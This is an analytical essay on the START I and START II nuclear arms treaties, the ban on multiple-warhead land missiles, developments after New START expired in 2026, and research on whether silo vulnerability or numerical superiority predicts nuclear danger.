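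Gorbachev's concessions are weaker evidence. He complained to James Baker, George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his. But he made his partly because he needed to cut military spending and, by 1991, wanted Western financial help. He also thought small advantages hardly mattered when each country could destroy the other. If he was right, START I may have tilted the balance without making the Soviet Union much less safe.

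American analysts also had a reason to keep pressing for cuts in silo missiles after mobile ones appeared. Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that if Moscow kept all its large silo missiles and added mobile ones, it would have one force for a first salvo and another to hold in reserve. The mobile missiles would protect the Soviet ability to retaliate without making American silos any safer. The United States eventually accepted the mobile missiles it could not target, although it also wanted the option of building its own, and Congress was attached to Midgetman.

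### Was the test unfair, or was it the wrong test?

Cameron's evidence supports the claim that Washington applied the stability test selectively. It doesn't follow that vulnerability to a first strike is the wrong thing to measure. The selectivity is easiest to see by asking the same two questions about four weapons:

| Weapon | Can it threaten silos? | Is it easy to destroy? | Treatment in START I |
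|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | Yes, with ten warheads | Yes | Cut by half |
| MX in a silo | Yes, with ten warheads | Yes | No special limit |
| Trident II | Yes | Not at sea | No special limit |
| Mobile SS-25 | At most one silo per missile | Not once dispersed | Cap on mobile warheads and small bases |

The MX had the same faults as the SS-18 but got no special limit. The exception was small, since the United States had only 50 MXs compared with 308 SS-18s, but it is hard to defend on grounds of stability.

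The Trident II is a more difficult case because its longer range made retaliation more secure, by giving American submarines more ocean to hide in, while its accuracy threatened the silos that the Soviet Union relied on. American officials emphasised the first effect and repeated an argument they had made for the MX, that the threat to silos would push Moscow towards mobile missiles. Moscow could have made the same argument about the SS-18, which threatened American silos.

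A fair test would count both effects for both countries. Kent's index does this, at least in principle, because an accurate American warhead increases what the Soviet Union loses by waiting. Cameron criticises Washington for departing from Schelling and Halperin's idea of stability, which suggests he sees some value in the idea.

Judging stability means deciding which weapons are dangerous, and each government prefers to pick the other's. A critic therefore has some grounds for saying that a measure this easy to manipulate will always favour the stronger negotiator. But counting launchers or warheads doesn't remove the problem. Henry Jackson chose units that made the Soviet Union look further ahead, and START I's bomber rules let the United States deploy more warheads under an equal limit. To show that vulnerability is the wrong measure, a critic would need evidence that it has little to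 do with whether leaders start wars.

Washington could have made the test fairer by applying it to every MIRVed missile in a silo, including the MX. While START I was being negotiated, Bush's advisers were discussing a proposal on de-MIRVing. In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft advised Bush to hold back a concession on bombers and cruise missiles until they had settled that proposal, and then to offer Moscow the concession as a "sweetener".

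## What START II banned and why it never took force

In June 1990, a year before they signed START I, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on goals for the next treaty. Their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (American Presidency Project) emphasised removing incentives for a first strike, reducing the concentration of warheads on delivery vehicles, and favouring weapons that could survive an attack. The Scowcroft Commission had made much the same recommendations in 1983.

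The statement singled out heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs, but it also called for a lower concentration of warheads on delivery vehicles "as a whole", which would include submarines, and for "an appropriate relationship" between offensive weapons and defences. START II banned multiple warheads only on land-based missiles and left defences to other agreements, and Russians objected to both choices.

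### From a proposal to a signature

Bush publicly proposed in September 1991 that both countries give up all their MIRVed ICBMs. The Soviet Union broke up in December, and in January 1992 he made a fuller offer to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), Bush proposed a ban on MIRVed ICBMs, a limit of 4,700 actual warheads, and a one-third cut in the warheads on American Trident submarines.

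Yeltsin agreed with the ban in principle but thought the offer unfair because it would mainly cut Russia's land-based missiles, its strongest force, and leave the United States ahead in bombers and submarine warheads. The United States then offered deeper cuts at sea. It had expected to keep about 3,456 submarine warheads under START I, so a one-third cut would have left roughly 2,300. The final limit was 1,750, about half the number expected under START I.

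The two presidents signed a Joint Understanding on these lines on 17 June 1992. The same day they endorsed cooperation on missile defence.

In the autumn, Russian negotiators proposed changes to the June terms, and American officials worried that some of them would let Russia rebuild its forces quickly. In the last weeks of December the United States made two concessions. Russia could keep 105 of its 170 SS-19 missiles if each carried one warhead, and it could put single-warhead missiles in 90 of the silos built for the SS-18. In return, Russia agreed to destroy all its SS-18 missiles. Bush and Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993, less than three weeks before Bush left office.

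### The limits in each phase

The text of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (START II)* (1993) sets these limits on each country's deployed warheads:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 3,800 to 4,250 | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,700 to 1,750 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |
| Original deadline | Seven years after START I took force | 1 January 2003 |

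Where the table gives a range, only the upper figure was a limit, because each country could choose a number within the range or below it. The first-phase limit on heavy ICBMs would have left Russia 65 SS-18s with ten warheads each. The second deadline would move up to the end of 2000 if the two countries agreed on an American aid programme within a year of the treaty taking force.

The ban covered missiles and their launchers, including test and training launchers, except for some launchers at space centres. After the second deadline, neither country could produce, acquire, flight-test or deploy a MIRVed ICBM. Submarine-launched missiles could still carry several warheads.

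START II counted each bomber as the number of nuclear weapons it was actually equipped to carry, which ended START I's generous discount. Each country could also exempt up to 100 bombers from the count by moving them to conventional missions, provided it had never equipped them with long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

The committee published estimates by the Congressional Research Service of the forces that each treaty would produce. These count real weapons, including the bomber weapons that START I left out:

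| Warheads | United States, START I | Russia, START I | United States, START II | Russia, START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,444 | 2,800 | 500 | 805 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,456 | 2,096 | 1,680 | 1,712 |
| Bombers | 4,504 | 1,888 | 1,260 | 744 |
| Total | 9,404 | 6,784 | 3,440 | 3,261 |

By these estimates, START II would have cut almost 6,000 warheads from the planned American force and about 3,500 from the Russian one, reducing the American lead from 2,620 warheads to 179. So although the ban on MIRVed ICBMs affected Russia more, someone who wanted equal numbers of warheads had good reason to prefer START II to START I.

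### Which missiles could stay

A country can reduce its warheads by downloading, which means removing some warheads from a missile that stays in service. It can later upload the missile by putting them back. START I allowed downloading, but under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a country could remove at most four warheads from a missile and at most 1,250 altogether. If it removed more than two from a missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to replace the platform after any reduction.

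The limit of four on how many warheads could be removed from a missile determined which missiles each country could keep under the ban on multiple warheads. A Minuteman III carried three, so the United States could remove two and keep the missile. An SS-19 carried six, so removing four would have left two, one more than the ban allowed. The American MX and the Russian SS-24 each carried ten, so neither country could keep them.

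START II let each country remove five warheads from up to 105 ICBMs of one existing type. In practice, this provision applied to Russia's SS-19s, which had to stay in silos that already held SS-19s. Russia would have to eliminate or convert the launchers of the other 65 missiles of this type. The treaty did not let Russia keep any SS-18s by removing warheads from them.

Russia would have to destroy 64 of the 154 SS-18 silos that START I left and could convert the other 90. To convert a silo, Russia would pour five metres of concrete into the bottom and fix a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18, according to the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993). American inspectors could check the work, and Russia promised to use the converted silos only for single-warhead missiles of the SS-25 type. Russia would also have to destroy the SS-18 missiles and their canisters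 or use the missiles to launch objects into space. START I had generally required countries to destroy launchers but not missiles.

The two allowances would have saved Russia a lot of money. The 105 SS-19s and the 90 reused silos accounted for nearly a quarter of the 805 ICBMs in the American estimate. Without them, Russia would have needed another 105 missiles and 195 launchers to reach that total.

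START II also dropped the overall limit of 1,250 and no longer required countries to replace the platforms. This made downloading cheaper, but it also made uploading easier.

### Why Russians objected

Cost was the most immediate problem. In December 1994 the former Soviet forces had 354 SS-25 missiles, and the American estimate was based on Russia eventually having 700 of them. Russia would have had to build about 350 more, and replace any that wore out, while struggling to pay for the forces it already had. If it built none and the rest of the estimate held, it would have had about 2,900 warheads to the Americans' 3,440.

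Linton Brooks, who had helped negotiate the treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the cheapest way for Russia to shrink its forces was to keep its newer SS-18s and SS-24s and scrap its submarines and single-warhead mobile missiles. He was explaining why the United States needed a treaty and couldn't rely on Russia's lack of money. But his explanation also confirmed the Russian complaint, because it meant START II would make Russia buy a more expensive kind of force.

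Russia did not have to build up to 3,500 warheads. A force of 2,900 would still have been enormous, and without SS-18s it would have given an attacker fewer valuable targets. That argument works for someone who cares mainly about vulnerability to a first strike, but a Russian legislator who cared about parity would have seen a choice between spending money the country didn't have and accepting fewer warheads than the United States. A further treaty with lower limits would have eased the problem, and in Helsinki in March 1997 the two governments said they were ready to negotiate one.

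Russians also objected to the exemption for submarines. Russia would have had to move most of its missile warheads from land to sea, while the United States already kept about half of its planned force at sea. The Americans planned to have 14 Trident submarines, each with 24 missiles carrying five warheads apiece. With 120 warheads aboard, a submarine in port is a much more tempting target than a silo with ten.

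The American reply was that an enemy can't easily find a submarine at sea. The committee used rough estimates of how many warheads would survive a first strike: 10 percent of those in silos, 65 percent of those on Tridents, and 30 percent of those on bombers. It calculated that 1,520 American warheads would survive under START II, or 44 percent of the total, compared with 40 percent under START I. Almost 1,100 of them would be on submarines.

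The calculation was somewhat optimistic about bombers, since the committee also noted that none had been on daily alert since September 1991. Even if all the bombers were lost, about 1,140 warheads would survive, which supports the case for keeping warheads at sea.

But the same reasoning supported allowing some MIRVed missiles on land. Part of the SS-24 force travelled by rail, and the committee expected 80 to 100 percent of mobile missiles to survive once they had dispersed. It also reported a belief that the SS-18 was the only Russian missile able to destroy hardened silos. If that was right, the SS-24 was not much use against American silos, whereas a Trident II could threaten Russian ones. The best argument for banning the SS-24 anyway was that only about 10 percent would survive in their garrisons, so, like the SS-25, it would have to disperse early in a crisis.

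### Putting the warheads back

Russian critics also worried that the United States could reverse its cuts faster than Russia could. The planned forces show that they had reason to. The United States would have had 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and room for three, and 336 Trident IIs with five warheads each and room for eight:

| Missiles under START II | Warheads planned | Warheads they could carry | Warheads that could be added |
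|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Minuteman III | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 336 Trident II | 1,680 | 2,688 | 1,008 |
| 105 SS-19 | 105 | 630 | 525 |

The United States could have added about 2,000 warheads to its missiles, and Russia about 500, because the Russian submarine missiles in the estimate already carried full loads and the SS-25 held only one warhead. The United States was also likely to move its 96 B-1B bombers to conventional missions, but it could return them to nuclear service after 90 days' notice. At the 16 weapons per aircraft listed in the treaty's documents, they would have added 1,536 weapons. Neither START treaty required a country to dismantle the warheads it removed.

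START II prohibited all such uploading, and START I's inspections would continue. Those rules would have worked as long as both countries stayed in the treaty, but either could leave on six months' notice. The United States had insisted on concrete and steel rings to stop Russia from putting SS-18s back in their silos. It did not accept anything as hard to reverse for its own Minutemen, and the treaty even removed START I's requirement for new platforms.

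The two governments later accepted that this was a problem. In a passage reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they said their next negotiations should make deep cuts irreversible and prevent "a rapid build-up in the numbers of warheads". Those negotiations never produced a treaty.

### Missile defence and the American case

START II would have left Russia with a smaller force, which made Russians more worried about missile defence, since even a modest defence might stop much of what survived an American first strike. In 1995 the ABM Treaty still limited such defences. But the Senate committee, in the same report that recommended START II, called a national missile defence "imperative" and said it would make the nuclear balance more stable. The committee had in mind accidental launches and attacks by other countries, but a Russian planner would also have had to consider how large the defence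 might become. Bush and Yeltsin had started talks on cooperation that could have helped, but the Clinton administration ended them.

The Americans answered these objections with a good general argument that the ban would make a crisis less dangerous for both countries. START I had done surprisingly little about the SS-18. Russia was halving that force, but the United States was planning to cut its silos from 1,000 to 550, so SS-18 warheads per American silo would fall only from 3.1 to 2.8.

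START II would eliminate Russia's SS-18s and leave it with 805 ICBM warheads, too few to aim two at each of 500 American silos. Even if Russia added submarine missiles to the attack, it would use up 1,000 warheads to destroy fewer than 500. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that such an attack would leave Russia at a significant disadvantage.

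Russia would have gained something similar. Its 195 remaining silos would each have held one warhead, whereas under START I its SS-18s alone would have put 1,540 warheads in 154 silos. Having one warhead per silo would have reduced the pressure on Russia to launch on an uncertain warning. The United States would have kept its accurate Tridents and done better out of the treaty in other ways, but on stability alone Russia had good reason to ratify it. Russia's strongest objections were that the treaty was expensive and that its benefits depended on American promises about uploading and missile defence.

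### Two ratifications that did not meet

START II could not take effect before START I did. START I was delayed until December 1994 because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first had to settle what would happen to the Soviet weapons on their territory. The Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, put off a vote for another four years.

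By then the original deadlines were unrealistic, so in 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved the final one from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, each side would still have had to deactivate the missiles and bombers due for elimination by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads. The treaty's main military effect would thus have come only a year late, and Russia would have had four more years to pay for dismantling the launchers.

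The protocol created a new difficulty because it also needed ratification, as did two sets of agreements on the ABM Treaty from the same year. One set established which former Soviet republics were parties to the treaty, and the other distinguished defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it allowed. In a statement printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999), the American and Russian governments promised to do everything they could to complete the ratification of START II.

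The Duma finally approved the treaty in April 2000, and Vladimir Putin signed the ratification law on 4 May. The law approved START II, the protocol and the ABM agreements, but it barred Russia from exchanging the documents that would bring START II into force until the United States had approved the protocol and the ABM agreements too. A month later, Bill Clinton and Putin welcomed the Russian vote in their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000). But Congress never approved the whole package, so the exchange never took place. Some reference works describe START II as effective from 2000, confusing the Russian vote with entry into force. The only obligation that applied from signature was a provisional promise not to transfer heavy ICBMs to anyone else.

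The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)* gives the end of the ABM Treaty as Russia's stated reason.

Missile defence explains why START II ended when it did, but probably not why the Duma took so long to ratify it. Russia could not easily afford the force the treaty called for, and leaving let it keep missiles it had already paid for. The United States also had less need to rescue the treaty, because the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty, also called SORT, three weeks before Russia withdrew. SORT limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012, well below START II's limit, but did not restrict multiple warheads on ICBMs.

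### MIRVs after START II

New START did not revive the ban either. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with a total of up to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) notes that each could decide how to divide its forces within those limits. To use its whole allowance, a country needed an average of 2.2 warheads for each missile or bomber. The Scowcroft Commission had criticised the early START proposals for the same incentive to put several warheads on a missile.

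The United States adopted START II's rule for its own ICBMs anyway. It retired the MX, and its land-based force now consists of 400 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each. Its submarine missiles still carry several warheads each. Russia kept some of its SS-18s and introduced the Yars, a newer multiple-warhead ICBM that it bases in silos and on trucks.

China had no part in START II. In 1995, the Senate committee cited an estimate that China had just four ICBMs, and listed the DF-41 as a missile under development. China has since put multiple warheads on its silo-based DF-5B, and American officials believe the mobile DF-41 can also carry several. A new ban would therefore require Russia and China to give up missiles they already have, while the United States would give up only the option of putting multiple warheads on its Minuteman missiles.

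The old dispute over reversible cuts also continued. By 2018 the United States had excluded 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52H bombers from its New START total because it had converted them. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected this and claimed the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. Russia declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers that year, with 1,444 warheads, so under the treaty it could add more launchers but not many more warheads.

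Under New START, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026), and inspected each other's bases. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia ended the inspections and data exchanges in 2023, although both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

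### Since February 2026

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Hours after the treaty ended, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. But according to Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" when a reporter asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the limits.

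The United States wants the next treaty to include China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because its arsenal was on a different scale. Tandon cites an estimate of at least 600 Chinese warheads, growing by about 100 a year since 2023. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000.

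This makes parity harder to define. Equal limits for all three countries would either let China build up to the level of the other two or require them to cut down to China's. A ban on MIRVed ICBMs avoids that difficulty because the limit is zero for everyone, but the governments would still have to agree on how many single-warhead missiles each could have.

Within days of the expiry, American forces began preparing for the possibility of adding warheads to their missiles. Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reported that Air Force Global Strike Command had said it could put more warheads on Minuteman IIIs if ordered to. It could also restore nuclear weapons to the 30 of its 76 B-52Hs that it had converted to conventional use.

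If all 400 Minutemen carried three warheads again, the force would gain 800 warheads, and each silo would be three times as valuable to an attacker. According to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, the Air Force would have to restore the platforms that hold several warheads and find enough warheads to put on them, and it was unclear how long this would take or what it would cost. In February there was no official decision to go ahead. Planners had designed the Minuteman's delayed replacement, the Sentinel, to carry a single warhead, but might now reconsider.

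On 3 March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test showed that the missile could still carry two re-entry vehicles, but it does not mean that any deployed Minuteman carries more than one warhead.

Submarines offer another way to add warheads. The United States closed four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines to comply with New START. It could now load missiles into them, according to Mail.ru's *NYT*, which relays a February New York Times report. Those 56 tubes could hold up to 448 warheads at eight per missile. By the measures of first-strike danger, this would be less worrying than adding warheads to the Minuteman missiles, although it would increase the number of accurate warheads that threaten Russian silos.

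Russian officials have used these plans to blame Washington for the end of New START. In July, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva said the treaty had lapsed because the United States was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", as translated in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). The phrase apparently refers to uploading. This explanation leaves out Russia's refusal of inspections since 2023. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that Moscow had no dialogue with Washington on arms control and saw no point in making new proposals.

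On 28 October, Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to upload warheads, which suggests that the administration had not announced a decision to do so by then.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks and set no date for the dialogue. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that they did not agree on its format or commit to a new treaty.

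## Does vulnerability or the balance of numbers better predict danger?

No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check which measure would have predicted one. Researchers have relied on substitutes, such as calculations of what an attack would achieve, mathematical models of crises, statistics on which side backed down in real ones, and a few false alarms from warning systems.

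### Silos when submarines survive

People who doubt that vulnerable silos matter usually point to the submarines. The Senate committee's figures for START II give a rough idea of how good that argument is. The committee assumed that a Russian first strike would leave the United States with 1,520 warheads, including only 10 percent of those in silos. If Russia left the 500 silos alone, the figure would be 1,970. Gregory Canavan's rule for damage, which gives each country 1,000 targets of value, shows how much the difference would matter to Russia:

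| American force | Warheads left if Russia attacks the silos | Russian targets destroyed | Warheads left if Russia spares the silos | Russian targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, submarines and bombers | 1,520 | 78% | 1,970 | 86% |
| Silos and bombers only | 428 | 35% | 878 | 58% |

If Russia used 1,000 warheads on the silos, it would save only about 8 percent of its targets with the submarines in place, compared with almost a quarter without them. On these figures, the sceptics are right about the United States.

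Their case is weaker for Russia. Of the 805 Russian ICBM warheads in the START II estimate, 195 would have been in silos and 610 on mobile launchers. If a surprise attack caught every Russian submarine in port, every bomber on the ground and every mobile missile in its garrison, the committee's 10 percent survival rate would leave Russia with about 80 warheads, enough to destroy 8 percent of American targets. If the mobile missiles had dispersed first and 80 percent of them survived, Russia would have about 510 warheads, enough to destroy 40 percent.

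That is a worst case, but Soviet planners had some reason to worry about their submarines. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces said that American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and that the United States was better at hunting the other side's. Ronald Reagan told his National Security Council in 1982 that submarines could be attacked before they fired. *Negotiating Primacy* interprets this as a hint at what the US Navy could do to the Soviet fleet. American negotiators did not stress this ability in public.

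Better accuracy can also reduce how many silos survive an attack without changing any number that a treaty counts. Suppose the United States aims two warheads at each of the 195 Russian silos, each warhead on a separate missile that works 85 percent of the time. If the median miss distance equals the lethal radius, about 64 silos survive. If engineers halve the miss distance, about eight survive.

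### Models of a crisis

A government may never have a good reason to strike first, even if doing so would help. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which both sides have a first-strike advantage but neither ever uses it. He concluded that the usual reasoning about crisis stability puts too much weight on that advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

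*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) extends the result to more than two countries. In that paper, a crisis among M superpowers is completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three countries.

A simple case shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose each of three governments would strike only if it thought the chance of another striking first was more than two-thirds. Only one can strike first, so their chances of doing so can't add up to more than 100 percent. If all three judge those chances correctly, the chance that another strikes first averages at most two-thirds across them, so they can't all be frightened enough to strike. If only two might strike, the average for those two is at most one half, and if only one might, its chance of being struck first is zero.

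Vulnerability still matters because it helps set the threshold. In the earlier example, a government with exposed missiles would strike once it thought an attack was 60 percent likely, while one with better-protected missiles would wait until 95 percent. With three powers, only the 95 percent threshold is high enough for Powell's guarantee to hold. At 60 percent, war isn't certain, but the result no longer rules it out. The simple version of the result also assumes that governments judge each other's intentions correctly, which is hard in a crisis.

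Other models are less reassuring. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two more elaborate versions of an existing model of escalation. The solution could switch from waiting to pre-emption depending on how they set up the game and what values they gave the outcomes. So a model can show that a first-strike advantage need not lead to war, but someone still has to judge which model a real crisis resembles.

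Vulnerable nuclear forces may also prevent some wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) describes a model in which an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the probability of conventional war. Governments that fear rapid escalation have more reason to avoid fighting.

This matters because the commission thought a conventional war between the two blocs was the most likely way for nuclear war to begin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that secure forces give a 10 percent chance of conventional war and a 5 percent chance that it turns nuclear. The overall risk of nuclear war is then 0.5 percent. If vulnerable forces reduce the chance of conventional war to 2 percent but raise the chance that it turns nuclear to 20 percent, the overall risk is 0.4 percent. Slightly different guesses would reverse the result. So someone who measures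 only what happens once a crisis has begun could misjudge the total danger.

### Who wins a crisis?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested a general version of the commission's fear that a country ahead in weapons would take more risks in a crisis. He treated a crisis as a contest in risk-taking. The country with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a war, so it is willing to accept more risk, and its opponent is more likely to back down.

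His data cover 20 crises, from the Korean War to the 2001 confrontation between India and Pakistan. He recorded each of the 26 pairs of opponents once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The country with more warheads was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength, second-strike capability and what was at stake.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalyzed the same data and found the result fragile. The two records of a crisis are not independent, since one side's victory is the other's defeat. Kroenig's statistics were supposed to allow for this by grouping the records, but a faulty variable sorted them into 17 groups instead of 26. With the original grouping, an association this strong would appear by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if arsenal size made no difference. Correcting the error raised that probability to 4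 in 100, and a stricter adjustment for the small number of cases raised it to 7 in 100, just above the usual limit of 5 in 100 for statistical significance.

A result that moves from 4 to 7 in 100 hasn't been refuted. The bigger problem is how much depends on a few historical judgements. In their draft, Higgins and colleagues propose these changes:

| Crisis | Original coding | Proposed change | Main reason |
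|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Stalemate for the Soviet Union | Soviet victory | The United States did not get North Korea's surrender |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | France included | Remove France | France had no usable arsenal until 1964 |
| Congo, 1964 | United States against Soviet Union | Remove the crisis | The United States played only a small part |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Israel included | Remove Israel | The CIA believed Israel had no nuclear weapons yet |
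| Ussuri River, 1969 | Soviet victory over China | Stalemate | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | American victory | Stalemate | China achieved some of its aims too |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001 | One side superior | Neither superior | Estimates of the two arsenals overlap |

Some of these are easier to accept than others. It is hard to see how France could have been in a nuclear crisis when it had no nuclear weapons. The Taiwan case depends on whether China really meant to invade, which is much less clear. The Indian and Pakistani figures show how uncertain the numerical balance itself can be, since estimates ranged from practically no weapons to 90 for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan.

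Higgins and colleagues then simulated the data many times, making each change with a set probability. When that probability was only about 5 percent, superiority was no longer significant even at the looser standard of 10 in 100. This is weaker evidence against the result than it may seem, because the result was already close to that limit, at 7 in 100, before they changed any cases. A more telling test changed only the Korean and Ussuri cases, where Kroenig had departed from the standard database of crises. Giving his version and the database's version equal weight was enough to make the result no longer significant.

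Another weakness, which better coding could not fix, is that the countries with larger nuclear arsenals nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions were the Angolan and Afghan crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. The data include no democracy with stronger conventional forces but a smaller nuclear arsenal than its opponent, so any estimate of how one would have done is an extrapolation. When Higgins and colleagues recorded conventional superiority as a simple yes or no instead of a share of total strength, the effect of nuclear superiority was no longer statistically significant.

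Assured second-strike capability held up better as a predictor. Countries that had it were more likely to win, and the result was significant at the 5 percent level in all but two of the versions they tried, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. The finding is also about who wins, not how close the two sides came to war. If anything, it suggests that countries without secure forces tended to give way. None of those countries launched a first strike, although under a theory of crisis instability they were the ones with a reason to fire early.

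### Threats, and what leaders thought they were doing

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in the same issue of *International Organization* as Kroenig's article. They examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one country demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed countries were no more likely to get their way than others, and having the larger arsenal did not help.

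Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear powers and counted a victory for either side, so a country that held on to what it had could count as a winner. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands, most of which did not involve two nuclear powers. Their data might record the same episode as a failed threat by the other side. Both could be right if a larger arsenal helps a country resist pressure but doesn't help it make new gains.

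Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, think supporters of superiority confuse deterring an attack with extracting concessions. Weapons that can do the first aren't necessarily much use for the second. They point to John Kennedy, who decided during the Cuban missile crisis that superiority was not worth relying on, even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

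The Cuban missile crisis can also support the view that the balance of numbers matters, since the Soviet Union had fewer nuclear weapons and withdrew its missiles. But Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so whether the outcome was an American victory is a matter of judgement.

Later research has not settled the question. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, reports that statistical studies still conflict, while much of the historical work finds little benefit in nuclear superiority. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflict partly to differences in how nuclear crises work, which make the results sensitive to how cases are chosen and coded. An average across crises as different as Cuba, the Congo and Kargil may not describe any of them well.

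Soviet weapons policy is useful evidence because it shows what planners spent money on. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in launchers, which should have reassured anyone who cared mainly about parity. But researchers at two government institutes warned that American MIRVs would destroy Soviet silos, and the government responded with stronger silos and later with mobile missiles. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, by the late 1970s improved Minuteman warheads and new cruise missiles had Soviet leaders worried that the United States might be able to win a nuclear war or force them to submit in a crisis.

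This is good evidence that vulnerability drove the arms race. It is weaker evidence about crises, because the arms race decisions took years and a leader in a crisis might have only minutes.

### The false alarms

A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them on warning of an attack, so a false warning could start a war. Warning systems failed several times when both countries were most worried about silo vulnerability.

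On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of another attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The same fault recurred three days later.

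The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

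Machines failed on both sides in these episodes, but the episodes don't show that vulnerable silos caused the failures, since a chip can break whether or not the silos are safe. They also don't show that vulnerability made people more willing to believe an alarm. In 1979 and 1980 most American warheads were on submarines and bombers, so American officers could risk waiting. In 1983 most Soviet warheads were on land, and Petrov still didn't report an attack. But his job was to pass on a warning, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

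The fact that all four alarms ended harmlessly isn't very reassuring either. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of war, there would still have been a 32 percent chance of getting through all of them. The record may also be biased toward harmless endings, because a nuclear war might have left few historians to record it.

To see the danger of vulnerability, suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also falsely reports one about once in 1,000 days. On a day when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being real. The government with exposed missiles in the earlier example would then strike, because its threshold is 60 percent, while the government with better-protected missiles would wait, because its threshold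 is 95 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why several false alarms could pass without a launch in calmer times and still be a poor guide to the next crisis. In this example, better sensors and better-protected missiles can both reduce the risk.

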